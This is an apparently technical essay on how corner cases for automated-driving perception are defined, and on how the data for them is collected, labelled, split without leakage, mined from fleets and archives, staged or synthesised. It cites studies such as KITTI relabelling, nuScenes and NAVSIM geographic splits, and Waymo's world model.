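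Suppose an image patch has a 5 percent chance of showing a pedestrian, and every wrong answer has a loss of 1 before weighting. Close to the car, a missed pedestrian has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1. The expected loss is then 0.5 for answering "no pedestrian" and 0.95 for answering "pedestrian", so the minimum is 0.5. For a distant patch where both weights are 1, the minimum is 0.05. With $\tau = 0.3$, only the nearby patch is a corner case, even though the classifier is equally unsure about both.

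If $p(y\mid x)$ is the true probability, the minimum in the formula is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, so it does not depend on the trained model. A clear photograph of a bear would score near zero, because the correct answer is not in doubt. To find the cases where more training would help, developers have to substitute the model's own probabilities, but then the score can miss confident mistakes. If the model assigns a 99 percent probability to the bear being a patch of road, the score is again low. Calibration, which adjusts a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, helps on familiar data but may not carry over to unfamiliar data. On a labelled test set, developers can more simply check whether the weighted loss of the model's actual answer exceeds $\tau$.

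*What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, 2023) shows one way to set the weights for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a category to every pixel. It combines five criteria: crowding, the model's lack of confidence, an unusual location for that type of object, time to collision, and the cost of the injuries that could result from confusing one category with another. For time to collision, it assumes a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 metres. These choices are reasonable, but another team could defend quite different ones. Because the model's confidence is one of the criteria, how relevant an error is depends partly on the model.

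Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to the weighted loss on both grounds, the vague weights and the dependence on a specific model. They define corner cases by the training data instead. A new input $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$ is a corner case if

$$P_D(\tilde x,\tilde y)\approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two kinds:

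- In a semantic corner case, something unfamiliar appears in part of an otherwise familiar image. The label has a probability near zero, as does the affected part of the image, but the image as a whole does not. The bear is an example.
- In a covariate corner case, the contents are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in snow or at night. The image has a probability near zero and the label does not.

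This removes the relevance weights but still depends on a model. Almost every new photograph differs from every training photograph in some pixels, so counting exact matches would give it a probability of zero. Estimating the probability therefore requires a measure of similarity between images. Schmidt and colleagues pass each image through a trained segmentation network, average the network's internal features, and measure how densely the training images surround the result. A different network would produce different features, which could change which images count as isolated.

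### The same inputs under each definition

The definitions come apart when applied to the same inputs. The table assumes a car's perception system whose ODD lists visibility, brightness and distance, with only the fog at a limit:

| Input | Position in the ODD | Scene level | Weighted loss | Training-data density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog at the visibility limit | Edge case | Domain | No, if it hardly affects the model | Barely |
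| Rush-hour traffic jam | Nominal | Scene | No, if the model copes | Depends on the data |
| Bear in a residential street | Nominal or novelty | Object | Yes, if the model is unsure | Yes, semantic |
| Person stepping out from behind a trailer | Nominal | Scenario | Yes, if the model is unsure | Not decidable from one image |
| Overtaking a cyclist | Nominal | Scenario | Yes, if the model still makes serious errors | No, if well represented |

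Traffic jams are the clearest example of how lists of corner cases based on human intuition can be wrong. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive without constant supervision, operated only in traffic jams. For the developers of those systems, an empty road would be the unusual input.

Rare inputs can also be easy. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues picked three images for each type of corner case from Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets, and scored a segmentation model on them. The model did about as well on the object-level images (80.1 percent) as on the whole validation set (80.2 percent), but reached only 54.1 percent on the domain-level ones. Three images per type are far too few to rank the levels, but they are enough to show that the listed types of corner case are not always difficult for a model.

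Low density doesn't guarantee that a model will perform worse, either. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Cityscapes images. Their density score ranked a random foggy image as more unusual than a random clear one only 68 percent of the time for the lightest fog, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 98.5 percent of the time for the densest. Segmentation was about 7 points worse in the densest fog than in the lightest. But when they fogged a dataset of small obstacles on roads, only one of the two models they tested became worse at finding obstacles as the fog thickened. The other improved slightly, from 66.6 to 69.6 on a precision score, even though the images had moved away from the training data.

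The Tempe crash shows that common inputs can be hard. Uber's operators routinely saw jaywalkers, and a woman pushing a bicycle across the road was probably an ordinary input in terms of its position in the ODD. The input would count as a corner case on a scene-level list because a known object was in an unusual place, and under a loss-based definition because the label was wrong. The density definition can't be applied without a count of such people in Uber's training data.

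### Choosing data when the definition moves

If corner cases are defined relative to the model or its training data, the set of corner cases can change with each retraining. Schmidt and colleagues accept that a kind of weather stops being a corner case once developers train on it. This is mostly an advantage when choosing training data, because labels cost money and another hundred images of a case the model already handles will teach it little. But developers may wrongly assume that a case is solved because it is in the data. A few foggy images can raise the density of training data around such images without making the model reliable in fog.

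Defining corner cases as the inputs a model fails on can bias test comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5 percent of 10,000 images, and their failures are unrelated. A developer uses A's 500 failures as the corner-case test set. A scores 0 percent on it by construction, while B fails on about 25 of the images and scores about 95 percent, although it is no better than A. Real models share many of their failures, which reduces the bias but usually doesn't remove it. Testing B on its own failures instead doesn't help, since B would then score 0 percent as well.

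A list that does not depend on the model avoids this, but it includes cases that the model handles easily. In a training set, these are often wasted effort, as a defender of the effect-based definition would argue. In a test set, a correct answer at Mach 0.4 and sea level is evidence that the model works there, and a safety argument needs that evidence even if the case is easy. The model could also start failing there after its next retraining.

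A sensible approach uses the current model's errors to choose what to label for training, and defines the test cases by conditions in the world. Developers can still use errors to extend the test list if they first turn them into conditions. If many of A's failures show people pushing bicycles at night, developers can add "person pushing a bicycle at night" to the list and collect new images of it, including ones that A would have classified correctly. They can then test both models on the same condition, using images that were not chosen because either model failed on them. The condition stays on the list after a later model has learned it.

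## How are the data collected, labelled and split?

To include a condition such as "person pushing a bicycle at night" in a dataset, developers have to record examples of it, label them and decide which ones to keep for testing. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, organises this work as a lifecycle. As Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, implement it by recording and labelling, verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its intended use, and then maintain it. Validation is needed because a dataset can meet its requirements and still be unsuitable for its intended use. For example, one requirement in the paper is at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated, but if all of them are, it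 passes even when every image shows the same street.

### Planning what to record

Unplanned driving mostly yields more of what existing datasets already contain. In October 2026, Kroth and colleagues described a design process for urban truck and tram datasets that starts from the situations the vehicle has to handle, such as turning with a trailer in a narrow street. They break each situation into elements of the six-layer model, look for those elements in existing datasets and plan recordings of whatever is missing. After each recording campaign, they repeat the comparison and plan the next one to fill the remaining gaps.

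For road layout, software can do much of the comparison. Kroth and colleagues take the GPS positions in an existing dataset and query OpenStreetMap for features near them. They then run the same kind of query on the area where they intend to drive, a circle of 10 km around the centre of Darmstadt in Germany. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, ten in the truck dataset TruckScenes, and 33 in the Darmstadt area that trucks can use. The area also has 49 tram crossings and a few intersections where both streets are about 2.5 metres wide, slightly less than the legal width of a truck. (The widths come from volunteers, so some may be wrong.)

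The 33 roundabouts are places to visit, while the other two counts are of places already recorded, so the comparison shows what a campaign could add. Counting places is the right measure because 500 drives through one roundabout still show only one roundabout.

Some conditions are much easier to plan for than others. A crew can choose its vehicle, sensors and route, and can wait for rain. It can't plan for roadworks or arrange for a child to run into the road, so Kroth and colleagues leave such events to chance during recording. (Developers can also search old recordings, stage events or simulate them.)

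Crash datasets can lack the most severe crashes because the impact destroys the recording hardware. This problem was described by a product owner who analyses crash data from vehicle fleets, one of 16 practitioners at nine organisations interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026). A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10 percent, which the product owner estimated account for 95 percent of fatal accidents. Those percentages are one practitioner's estimate, but the mechanism is convincing. Collecting more driving data doesn't help, because the same kinds of crashes will be missing. Information about them has to come from outside the vehicle, for instance from accident investigators.

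### Metadata

Metadata are the facts stored alongside each image. They usually cost little to save during recording and can be impossible to recover later.

| Stored with each image | Later use |
|---|---|
| Position and time | Looking up road layout and past weather; splitting by place or date |
| Recording, patient or slide identifier | Keeping related images together in the split |
| Sensor type, mounting and calibration | Finding errors specific to one camera or scanner |
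| Weather, light and roadworks as observed | Scoring the classifier separately in each condition |
| Source of the label and version of the instructions | Tracing and correcting systematic label errors |

RailSem19, a rail and tram dataset made from internet videos, has no satellite positions, so nobody can run the Darmstadt queries on it. Medical archives can have a similar gap. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) uses a public archive of 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients. The archive doesn't record which image came from which patient, so later users can't keep each patient's images in the same split.

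### Instructions and disagreement

Annotators work from written instructions that define the categories and explain, for example, how to box a half-hidden person. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts on driving data and identified 18 recurring types of error. Bad instructions contributed to many of them. One expert described instructions to label "relevant" pedestrians that didn't strictly define relevance, and another complained of 140-page guidelines. Another problem was a category list from the United States that didn't include trams.

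Requirements also pass from carmaker to supplier to annotator, and annotators often don't know what the labels are for. They need to know because the right labelling convention depends on the purpose. One interviewee warned against drawing bounding boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance.

When several people label the same object independently, their disagreement shows where the instructions or the image are unclear. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets in this way:

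1. Over three rounds, annotators marked every possible object with a point and added any that earlier rounds had missed.
2. Two annotators worked on the box around each point.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a category for each box.
4. Eleven more annotators judged the ambiguous cases, and experts removed duplicates.

The result is a soft label. If 6 of 11 annotators see a pedestrian, the label is 55 percent "pedestrian", and the developer has to decide how much agreement is enough. This choice can greatly change the number of missing labels counted. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, examined KITTI, an older driving dataset. It estimated that the original labels missed between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the minimum size and certainty required.

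Annotators can also agree because they were shown the same suggested label. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested category for each box, and to check its influence they asked others to label some of the same objects without one. For kitchen objects in the photo collection COCO, the suggestion raised the share of annotators choosing that category by about 17 percentage points. It had no such effect in KITTI. Saeeda and colleagues heard a related complaint that annotators approve whatever an automatic labelling tool proposes.

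### Label errors and measured performance

Penquitt and colleagues had experts search 500 or 600 images per dataset for visible objects without a label. They also scored several detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives the average precision of one detector, YOLOv8-L. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Dataset | Objects missing, original labels | Objects missing, new labels | Detector score, original labels | Detector score, new labels |
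|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| COCO (everyday photos) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photos) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 74.4 | 67.4 |

The KITTI row looks worse than it is because KITTI's makers deliberately left objects unlabelled in regions they marked "don't care", while the experts counted everything visible. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, missing labels amount to 2.4 percent of the original total. The detector was trained on the original labels, so much of its drop in performance probably reflects a change in what counts as an object.

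Cityscapes is a cleaner comparison. The new labels contain only 5 percent more objects, yet the detector's score rose by 6 points, presumably because some detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable, although on KITTI the detector Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first.

For safety, the direction of the error matters more than the ranking. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, but annotators overlooked the 100 hardest to see and labelled only the other 900. A detector finds 880 of the labelled pedestrians and 50 of the unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 20 of 900, or 2.2 percent, but its true miss rate is 70 of 1,000, or 7 percent. The evaluation also counts the 50 correct detections of unlabelled pedestrians as false alarms. If people and detectors tend to overlook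 the same pedestrians, incomplete labels make a detector look safer than it is.

Medical labels have similar problems, and correcting them can introduce bias. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024) studied 736,083 retinal photographs from a national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Ophthalmologists decided the correct labels for a random sample of the images on which the algorithm and the human graders disagreed, and the researchers used the resulting error rates to correct the counts for the whole programme. This can only improve the algorithm's score, because it turns some apparent mistakes into correct answers but never examines images on which the algorithm and the graders made the same mistake. A fair audit also needs a random sample of the images on which they agreed.

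### Why rare inputs get the worst labels

The most basic reason rare cases are hard to label, according to Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees, is that nobody can write instructions for a case nobody has foreseen. An annotator who sees a pedestrian on a scooter has to guess how to label it, and the next annotator may guess differently. Fog and darkness also make objects harder to see.

Labelling errors of a few pixels matter more for small objects, which are important because hazards are often first visible at a distance. Evaluators usually measure how well two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and often require a score of at least 0.5. If an annotator draws a box 4 pixels too far to one side, a box 40 pixels wide still scores 0.82 against the true one, but a box 10 pixels wide scores only 0.43. A detector that located the smaller object perfectly would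 therefore be marked wrong.

Checks are also weakest for rare inputs. A random audit of 600 images has only a 6 percent chance of including a condition that appears in one image out of 10,000. Automatic checks scale better. In one that an engineer described to Gopinath and colleagues, the engineer's team trains a model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually high loss as a sign of a bad label. But this check is circular, because the model learned from the same kind of labels, and a high loss can also mean that the label is right and the scene is rare.

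Penquitt and colleagues tested several automatic methods on the real errors they had found. The best one ranked a detector's apparent false alarms by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, it found 44 percent of the errors, but 72 percent of the labels it flagged were not errors.

Some difficult images never reach the annotators. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of dental X-ray models, found that nearly all the studies had excluded poor-quality images, which made their data easier than the images seen in routine practice.

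These studies don't measure how label errors vary with rarity, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A sensible precaution is to audit rare conditions separately, with more annotators and expert review for each image. There are few such images, so this needn't be expensive.

### Splitting by patient

A random split of images into training and test sets would be fine if every image were independent. But images come in groups, such as the frames of one video or the X-rays of one patient. Suppose that each patient has $k$ images and each image goes into training with probability $q$. The probability that the patient behind a given test image also appears in the training set is

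$$1-(1-q)^{k-1}.$$

If each patient has five images and a random 80 percent of all images go into training, about 99.8 percent of test images will come from patients who also have images in the training set. The classifier can then do well on the test by recognising a patient's anatomy, which will not help with a new patient. This is data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases has reached the model during training.

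The remedy is to keep all of a patient's data in one set or the other. Many researchers still don't do this, or don't say whether they did. Only four of the sixteen publications in the dental review confirmed that the data were split by patient. *MalariaNet* (2026) describes a popular malaria dataset of 27,558 blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Every filename contains the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually split the cells at random.

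*A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy* (2026) describes a better approach. The researchers trained the model on data from 230 patients at two hospitals, keeping each patient's images in the same split. They then tested the final model once on 70 patients from a third hospital.

Splitting by patient does not correct bias in how the data were collected. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* reports that they found none robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, partly because of biased datasets and insufficient validation. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) identified one cause. Developers had often taken positive and negative images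 from separate collections, so a model could tell the two groups apart by differences between the collections without detecting the disease. This shortcut still works when every patient in the test set is new. Even tests on outside data didn't reliably expose it, because those data can contain the same shortcuts. The better solution is to plan the dataset so that positive and negative cases come from the same population and are processed in the same way.

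### Splitting by place

Each nuScenes recording is in only one set, but the cars drove the same streets many times. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) reports that 79 percent of the validation samples and 86 percent of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. This overlap is less of a problem for detecting moving vehicles, because the traffic changes between visits. It matters more for the models studied in the paper, which map lanes and road edges from camera images, because lanes and road edges hardly change.

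When the split was redrawn so that training and test areas did not overlap, the best camera-based model's precision score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. One model trained on the old split had correctly drawn a lane divider hidden behind trucks, which it could hardly have worked out from the image. The old split also exaggerated the benefit of extra frames from the same drives. Using four times as many raised one model's score by up to 24.9 points on the old split, but by at most 0.7 on the new one.

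That comparison changes the test scenes along with the training data, so harder scenes could explain some of the drop. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They studied NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a car's planned path on recorded scenes, where 89.6 percent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographic split, then scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the version trained on the original split had often seen other drives through the same places.

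| Model | Score, original split | Score, geographic split | Scenes scored zero, original | Scenes scored zero, geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

These models plan paths, which is more than classification, but the leakage works in the same way. Ego-MLP serves as a control because it has no sensors and so can't recognise a street. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. The average scores understate the problem because the share of complete failures roughly doubled for two models.

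Löwens and colleagues, cited by Poh and colleagues, report some contrary evidence. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two other models on recorded scenes, both models lost about 11 points there. The models and tests differed, so both results may be correct.

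Whether a test can fairly reuse streets from the training data depends on what the developer wants to claim. Developers of a shuttle that will only drive one route can reasonably test it on that route, using data from later dates. A car that must handle unfamiliar roads needs test roads that are absent from the training data, and a runway detector for new airports needs test runways that are absent from it.

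### The price of separation

Splitting by group makes it harder to keep the sets similar. In Poh and colleagues' geographic split, Las Vegas supplies 56 percent of the test scenes, up from 34 percent. The problem is worst for rare conditions. nuScenes has four roundabouts, so a developer who tests on two unfamiliar ones has only two left for training. If an event was recorded only once, the recording can be used for training or testing but not both. Plans for rare conditions should therefore specify a minimum number of separate places, people or recordings, rather than rely on a count of images.

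Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker about these problems for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. One engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and split them randomly 70/30. Another became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in scenarios with little training data. Such results are a useful warning sign, because a rare scenario may come from one or two recordings, and a random split puts near-identical frames on both sides of the split.

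The engineers recommended splitting by time and location, then searching for similar images that the rule had missed. Some use a pretrained network such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. But similarity checks can miss leakage. One engineer had found drives through the same location in opposite directions, whose images looked very different.

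### Freezing the test set and controlling changes

After the split, developers freeze the test set, meaning they store it unchanged. One verification engineer told Babu and colleagues that a team had leaked data by repeatedly re-splitting its dataset, which left no valid test set. New training data can also cause leakage, even if the test set stays frozen. For example, if a car records a street that appears in the test set, adding that recording to the training set compromises the test. So developers need to repeat the leakage check whenever they add data.

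A frozen set still needs occasional changes. Annotators discover errors, and people may demand deletion of their data under European privacy law. Developers should then issue a new numbered version, record what changed and why, and score the previous model on the new version before comparing that model with a newer one. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of changed labels for a change in the model, and the KITTI scores show how large that effect can be. Abbaspour and colleagues also want each requirement traceable to the data and test results that depend on it, so that a developer who changes a requirement can tell which tests to repeat.

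Often nobody is responsible for this chain as a whole. Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees described teams that were responsible for a data source, a model or a check, with nobody responsible for the links between them. As a result, a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct before anyone noticed it.

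## Where do examples of rare cases come from?

A data plan may call for people pushing bicycles at night in thirty different places, but a crew could drive for weeks without meeting that many. Developers therefore supplement ordinary recording with four other sources:

| Source | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers in a fleet | Real events from everywhere the fleet drives | Events that the trigger fails to recognise |
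| Search of stored recordings | Real events without any new driving | Events that no vehicle recorded |
| Staged recordings | Chosen events with known distances and speeds | Real accidents, or a wide variety of people and places |
| Synthetic data | Any number of labelled examples of an event that somebody can describe | Proof that a real sensor would have produced the same data |

### Triggers in the vehicle

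A car with a full set of sensors for automated driving can generate 2.5 gigabytes of data per second, according to Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*. At that rate a 20-minute drive produces about 3 terabytes, nearly all of it ordinary traffic. A trigger is a condition that determines when the vehicle saves what its sensors have just recorded. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, describe three kinds:

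- Rule-based triggers apply limits to raw signals, as a crash recorder does.
- Semantic triggers respond to recognisable content, such as a person in the snow.
- Error-based triggers respond to a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour. In shadow mode, for example, the driving software runs without controlling the car, and the car saves data when the software would have acted differently from the driver.

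Writing a semantic trigger normally requires a programmer who knows the vehicle's signals. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an engineer type a request instead, such as one for pedestrians in snow. A language model translates the request into a short list of conditions in a fixed format. In the vehicle, an object detector looks for a person, another network checks for snow, and the system saves the data if both conditions hold.

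On 35 hand-labelled images, these triggers found 66 percent of the matches. A large vision-language model that judged each image directly found 75 percent, but it was the slowest method and needs a separate run for every request. The difference means little with so few images. More importantly, a trigger can be no better than the detector it relies on, and the detector is likely to be weakest on rare objects. In Tempe, a trigger for pedestrians would not have fired, because Uber's software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, but a trigger for objects whose category keeps changing would have.

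### One collection loop, step by step

The triggers above judge each moment by itself, so a vehicle would save the thousandth snowy pedestrian as readily as the first. The proposal in *From Big Data to Fast Data* is to make the decision depend on what the dataset still needs:

1. Engineers describe the dataset they want as a target $\theta^\star$, for example equal numbers of images with one, two or three vehicles.
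2. The vehicle reduces each new image $x$ to a few features $z$, such as the number of vehicles in it.
3. It compares $z$ with the target and with a running estimate $\hat\theta$ of the data so far, and calculates how useful the image would be.
4. It keeps the image or discards it. A discarded image is gone for good.
5. It updates the estimate before judging the next image.
6. The vehicle uploads what it kept, annotators label it, and developers retrain the model and revise the target.

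The paper's formal model covers the first five steps. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the wider loop, in which developers find a deployed model's errors, add suitable data and train the model again. The industry calls this a data flywheel. By their account, Tesla's flywheel had taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo uses an automatic critic to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles. Neither figure measures how much the loop reduced errors.

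*From Big Data to Fast Data* is a conceptual paper and measured no savings. The same group had tried a simple version in the 2025 paper, in which the probability of keeping an image was

$$\psi(z) = 1-\kappa\, e^{-d(z)^2/2}.$$

Here $d(z)$ is the image's distance from the average, in standard deviations, and $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1 as the system warms up. After warm-up, the vehicle never keeps a perfectly average image, but it keeps 39 percent of images one standard deviation from the average and 86 percent of those two standard deviations away.

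Reis and colleagues used this rule to even out the number of vehicles per image in a set of 1,356 images from a 20-minute drive. The system kept 817 images, discarding 39.8 percent, and a measure of imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.54. They did not train a model on the smaller dataset, so it is unknown whether it is better. Images with more than 17 vehicles stayed scarce, because a filter can't produce more of them. This version was only loosely a closed loop, because its running estimate included every image the car saw, even the discarded ones, so its decisions didn't depend on what it had kept.

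### Searching stored recordings

Companies with large archives can search them for rare events. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs for rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, an animal on the road or a driver cutting aggressively into the lane. They used rules and a multimodal language model to narrow the logs to 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent of the total. Human reviewers then accepted about 30 percent of those, or roughly 2,000 miles.

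Xu and colleagues conclude that such situations make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving, but the true share could be higher. The reviewers looked only at what the automatic search had kept, so they could remove false alarms but couldn't find situations the search had missed. The rules also rely on automatic labels for objects and their movements, so if the labelling software missed a person lying in the road, a rule about pedestrians would miss them too.

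Search by similarity doesn't need rules written in advance. CLIP, the network that some developers use to find near-duplicate images, can also turn a text query into the same kind of list of numbers, or vector, as an image. The software then ranks the images by

$$\text{similarity}(q, z_i) = \frac{q\cdot z_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the query's vector and $z_i$ the vector of image $i$. An engineer can also use an image as the query, for instance one that the classifier got wrong, and retrieve its nearest neighbours. *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) pairs CLIP with FAISS, a software library that makes such searches fast by accepting approximate answers.

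How well searching an archive works depends heavily on what you're looking for. *SearchAD* (2026) compares eight search methods on 90 rare classes, using average precision, which is high when the true matches come near the top of the ranking. The best method for fog reached 87 percent, while the best for wheelchairs reached only 5.7 percent. Much of the difference is probably because fog changes the whole image, while a wheelchair may occupy only a small patch. The method that did best on wheelchairs scored 1.6 percent on fog, so one search tool is unlikely to be enough. Even if a team's search finds no wheelchair users, its archive may still contain some.

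### Staged recordings

If nobody has recorded an event, a crew can sometimes stage it. For example, they can use a moving platform to bring a pedestrian dummy out from behind a van at a known distance and speed, and film it with a real camera in real light. They can repeat the event at dusk or in rain. But dummies don't move quite like people, and a few days on one test track provide little variety in clothing or background.

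*OVPD* (2026) removes the danger in another way, by running real automated cars among simulated traffic. A simulator generates the other vehicles and sends them to the car's controller, and the car physically brakes and steers in response. This is useful for studying how a car responds, but less useful for a classifier because the dataset's surround views are computer-rendered.

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) staged drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to find out which perception errors are dangerous. Two people sat at separate steering wheels that controlled the same car. One drove while seeing only the output of a segmentation network, which colours each pixel by its predicted category. The other saw the normal image and intervened, like a driving instructor, when a situation became dangerous. Each intervention saved the previous three seconds as a corner case.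 The researchers had stopped the network's training early so that it would make more mistakes, and they got a corner case every 3.34 km on average.

They then replaced 1,500 ordinary training images with 50 of these cases, all involving pedestrians. Since this also increased the number of pedestrians, they built another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but without the corner cases. They trained new networks on each set, and the same two people drove again without knowing which set the network had been trained on.

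| Training data | Pedestrian score, critical scenes | Pedestrian score, ordinary scenes | Distance driven | New corner cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 46.0 | 49.4 | 121 km | 13 |
| Extra pedestrians | 54.0 | 55.9 | 163 km | 21 |
| Corner cases | 56.8 | 53.8 | 153 km | 11 |

(The score is the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian pixels, out of 100.)

Corner cases per kilometre fell by about a third, from 13 in 121 km to 11 in 153 km, and Kowol and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works. But if the two networks were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable about one time in five. A rough 95 percent interval for the change in rate runs from a 70 percent decrease to a 50 percent increase. The network trained with extra pedestrians had the highest rate, although it recognised pedestrians better than the natural network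 in both kinds of scene. Every count also depended on when one of two people decided to intervene.

The pedestrian scores are better evidence because they are averages over five runs. They improved by 11 points on critical scenes, and simply adding pedestrians achieved 8 of those points. The remaining 3 may be a real benefit of choosing dangerous moments, though it came with a loss of 2 points on ordinary scenes. All of this was done in one simulator, so it doesn't show how the same cases would affect a network that uses data from real streets.

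### Synthetic data and the domain gap

The driving simulator CARLA draws its scenes from three-dimensional models, as a video game does. Because the software placed every object, it can label each pixel exactly with almost no extra work. Generative models instead learn from recordings what driving looks like, then produce new images or video from a text description or a layout of the scene. With either method, a developer can create a hundred different scenes of a child running into a street.

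Synthetic images can differ from camera images in noise, texture, lighting or the way people move. This difference is called the domain gap, and it matters when it keeps results on synthetic data from carrying over to real data. People can't reliably judge the gap by looking at the images, because a classifier may depend on details they don't notice.

One test is to train the same detector on different mixtures and compare the results on real images. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) does this with synthetic reconstructions of real drives through a target area. The table gives the average precision of two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions:

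| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of the target area | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real images of other areas | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic images from a separate set | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| The same, plus synthetic images of the target area | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real images of other areas, plus both synthetic sets | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Detectors trained only on synthetic images scored at least 3 and 6 points lower than those trained on real images of the target area. Adding the synthetic images to real ones from elsewhere closed the gap, though some of that gain may come from having more data. The synthetic images of the target area were also copies of recorded drives, so the result applies more to unfamiliar places than to rare events.

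A different test runs one fixed detector on real and synthetic versions of the same scenes. The detector should miss pedestrians in the same scenes in both versions, as well as at the same rate. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 real scenes and in 50 of the synthetic versions, but only three scenes are in both groups. Chance alone would produce about that much overlap, so the synthetic images give the right average miss rate but are almost no help in identifying which situations are dangerous.

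Too much synthetic data can make a detector worse. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) combines photographs from a county in Henan with game-engine scenes that include electric tricycles and roadside stalls. The best mixture had one synthetic image for every two real ones, and results were worse with much larger shares of synthetic images. The paper also cites a study in which accuracy peaked at four synthetic images for every real one. Apparently no ratio works everywhere, and *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied the question systematically. Developers have to find the best ratio for their own data, using real validation images.

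### Can a generator supply what nobody recorded?

The main objection to synthetic rare cases is that a simulator contains only what its makers modelled, and a generative model only what it learned from its training data. *From Big Data to Fast Data* accordingly rates both simulation and generative AI as "poor" at covering rare events, and real driving as "limited". (These are the researchers' judgements and not measurements.)

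The training data need not come from driving, however. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo adapted it to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, where other road users are, or the weather and time of day. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

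This weakens the objection, since a model can generate an elephant even if no Waymo car has recorded one. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated data matches real sensor data. Such figures would be hard to get for the elephant, because the company presumably has no real lidar recording of one for comparison.

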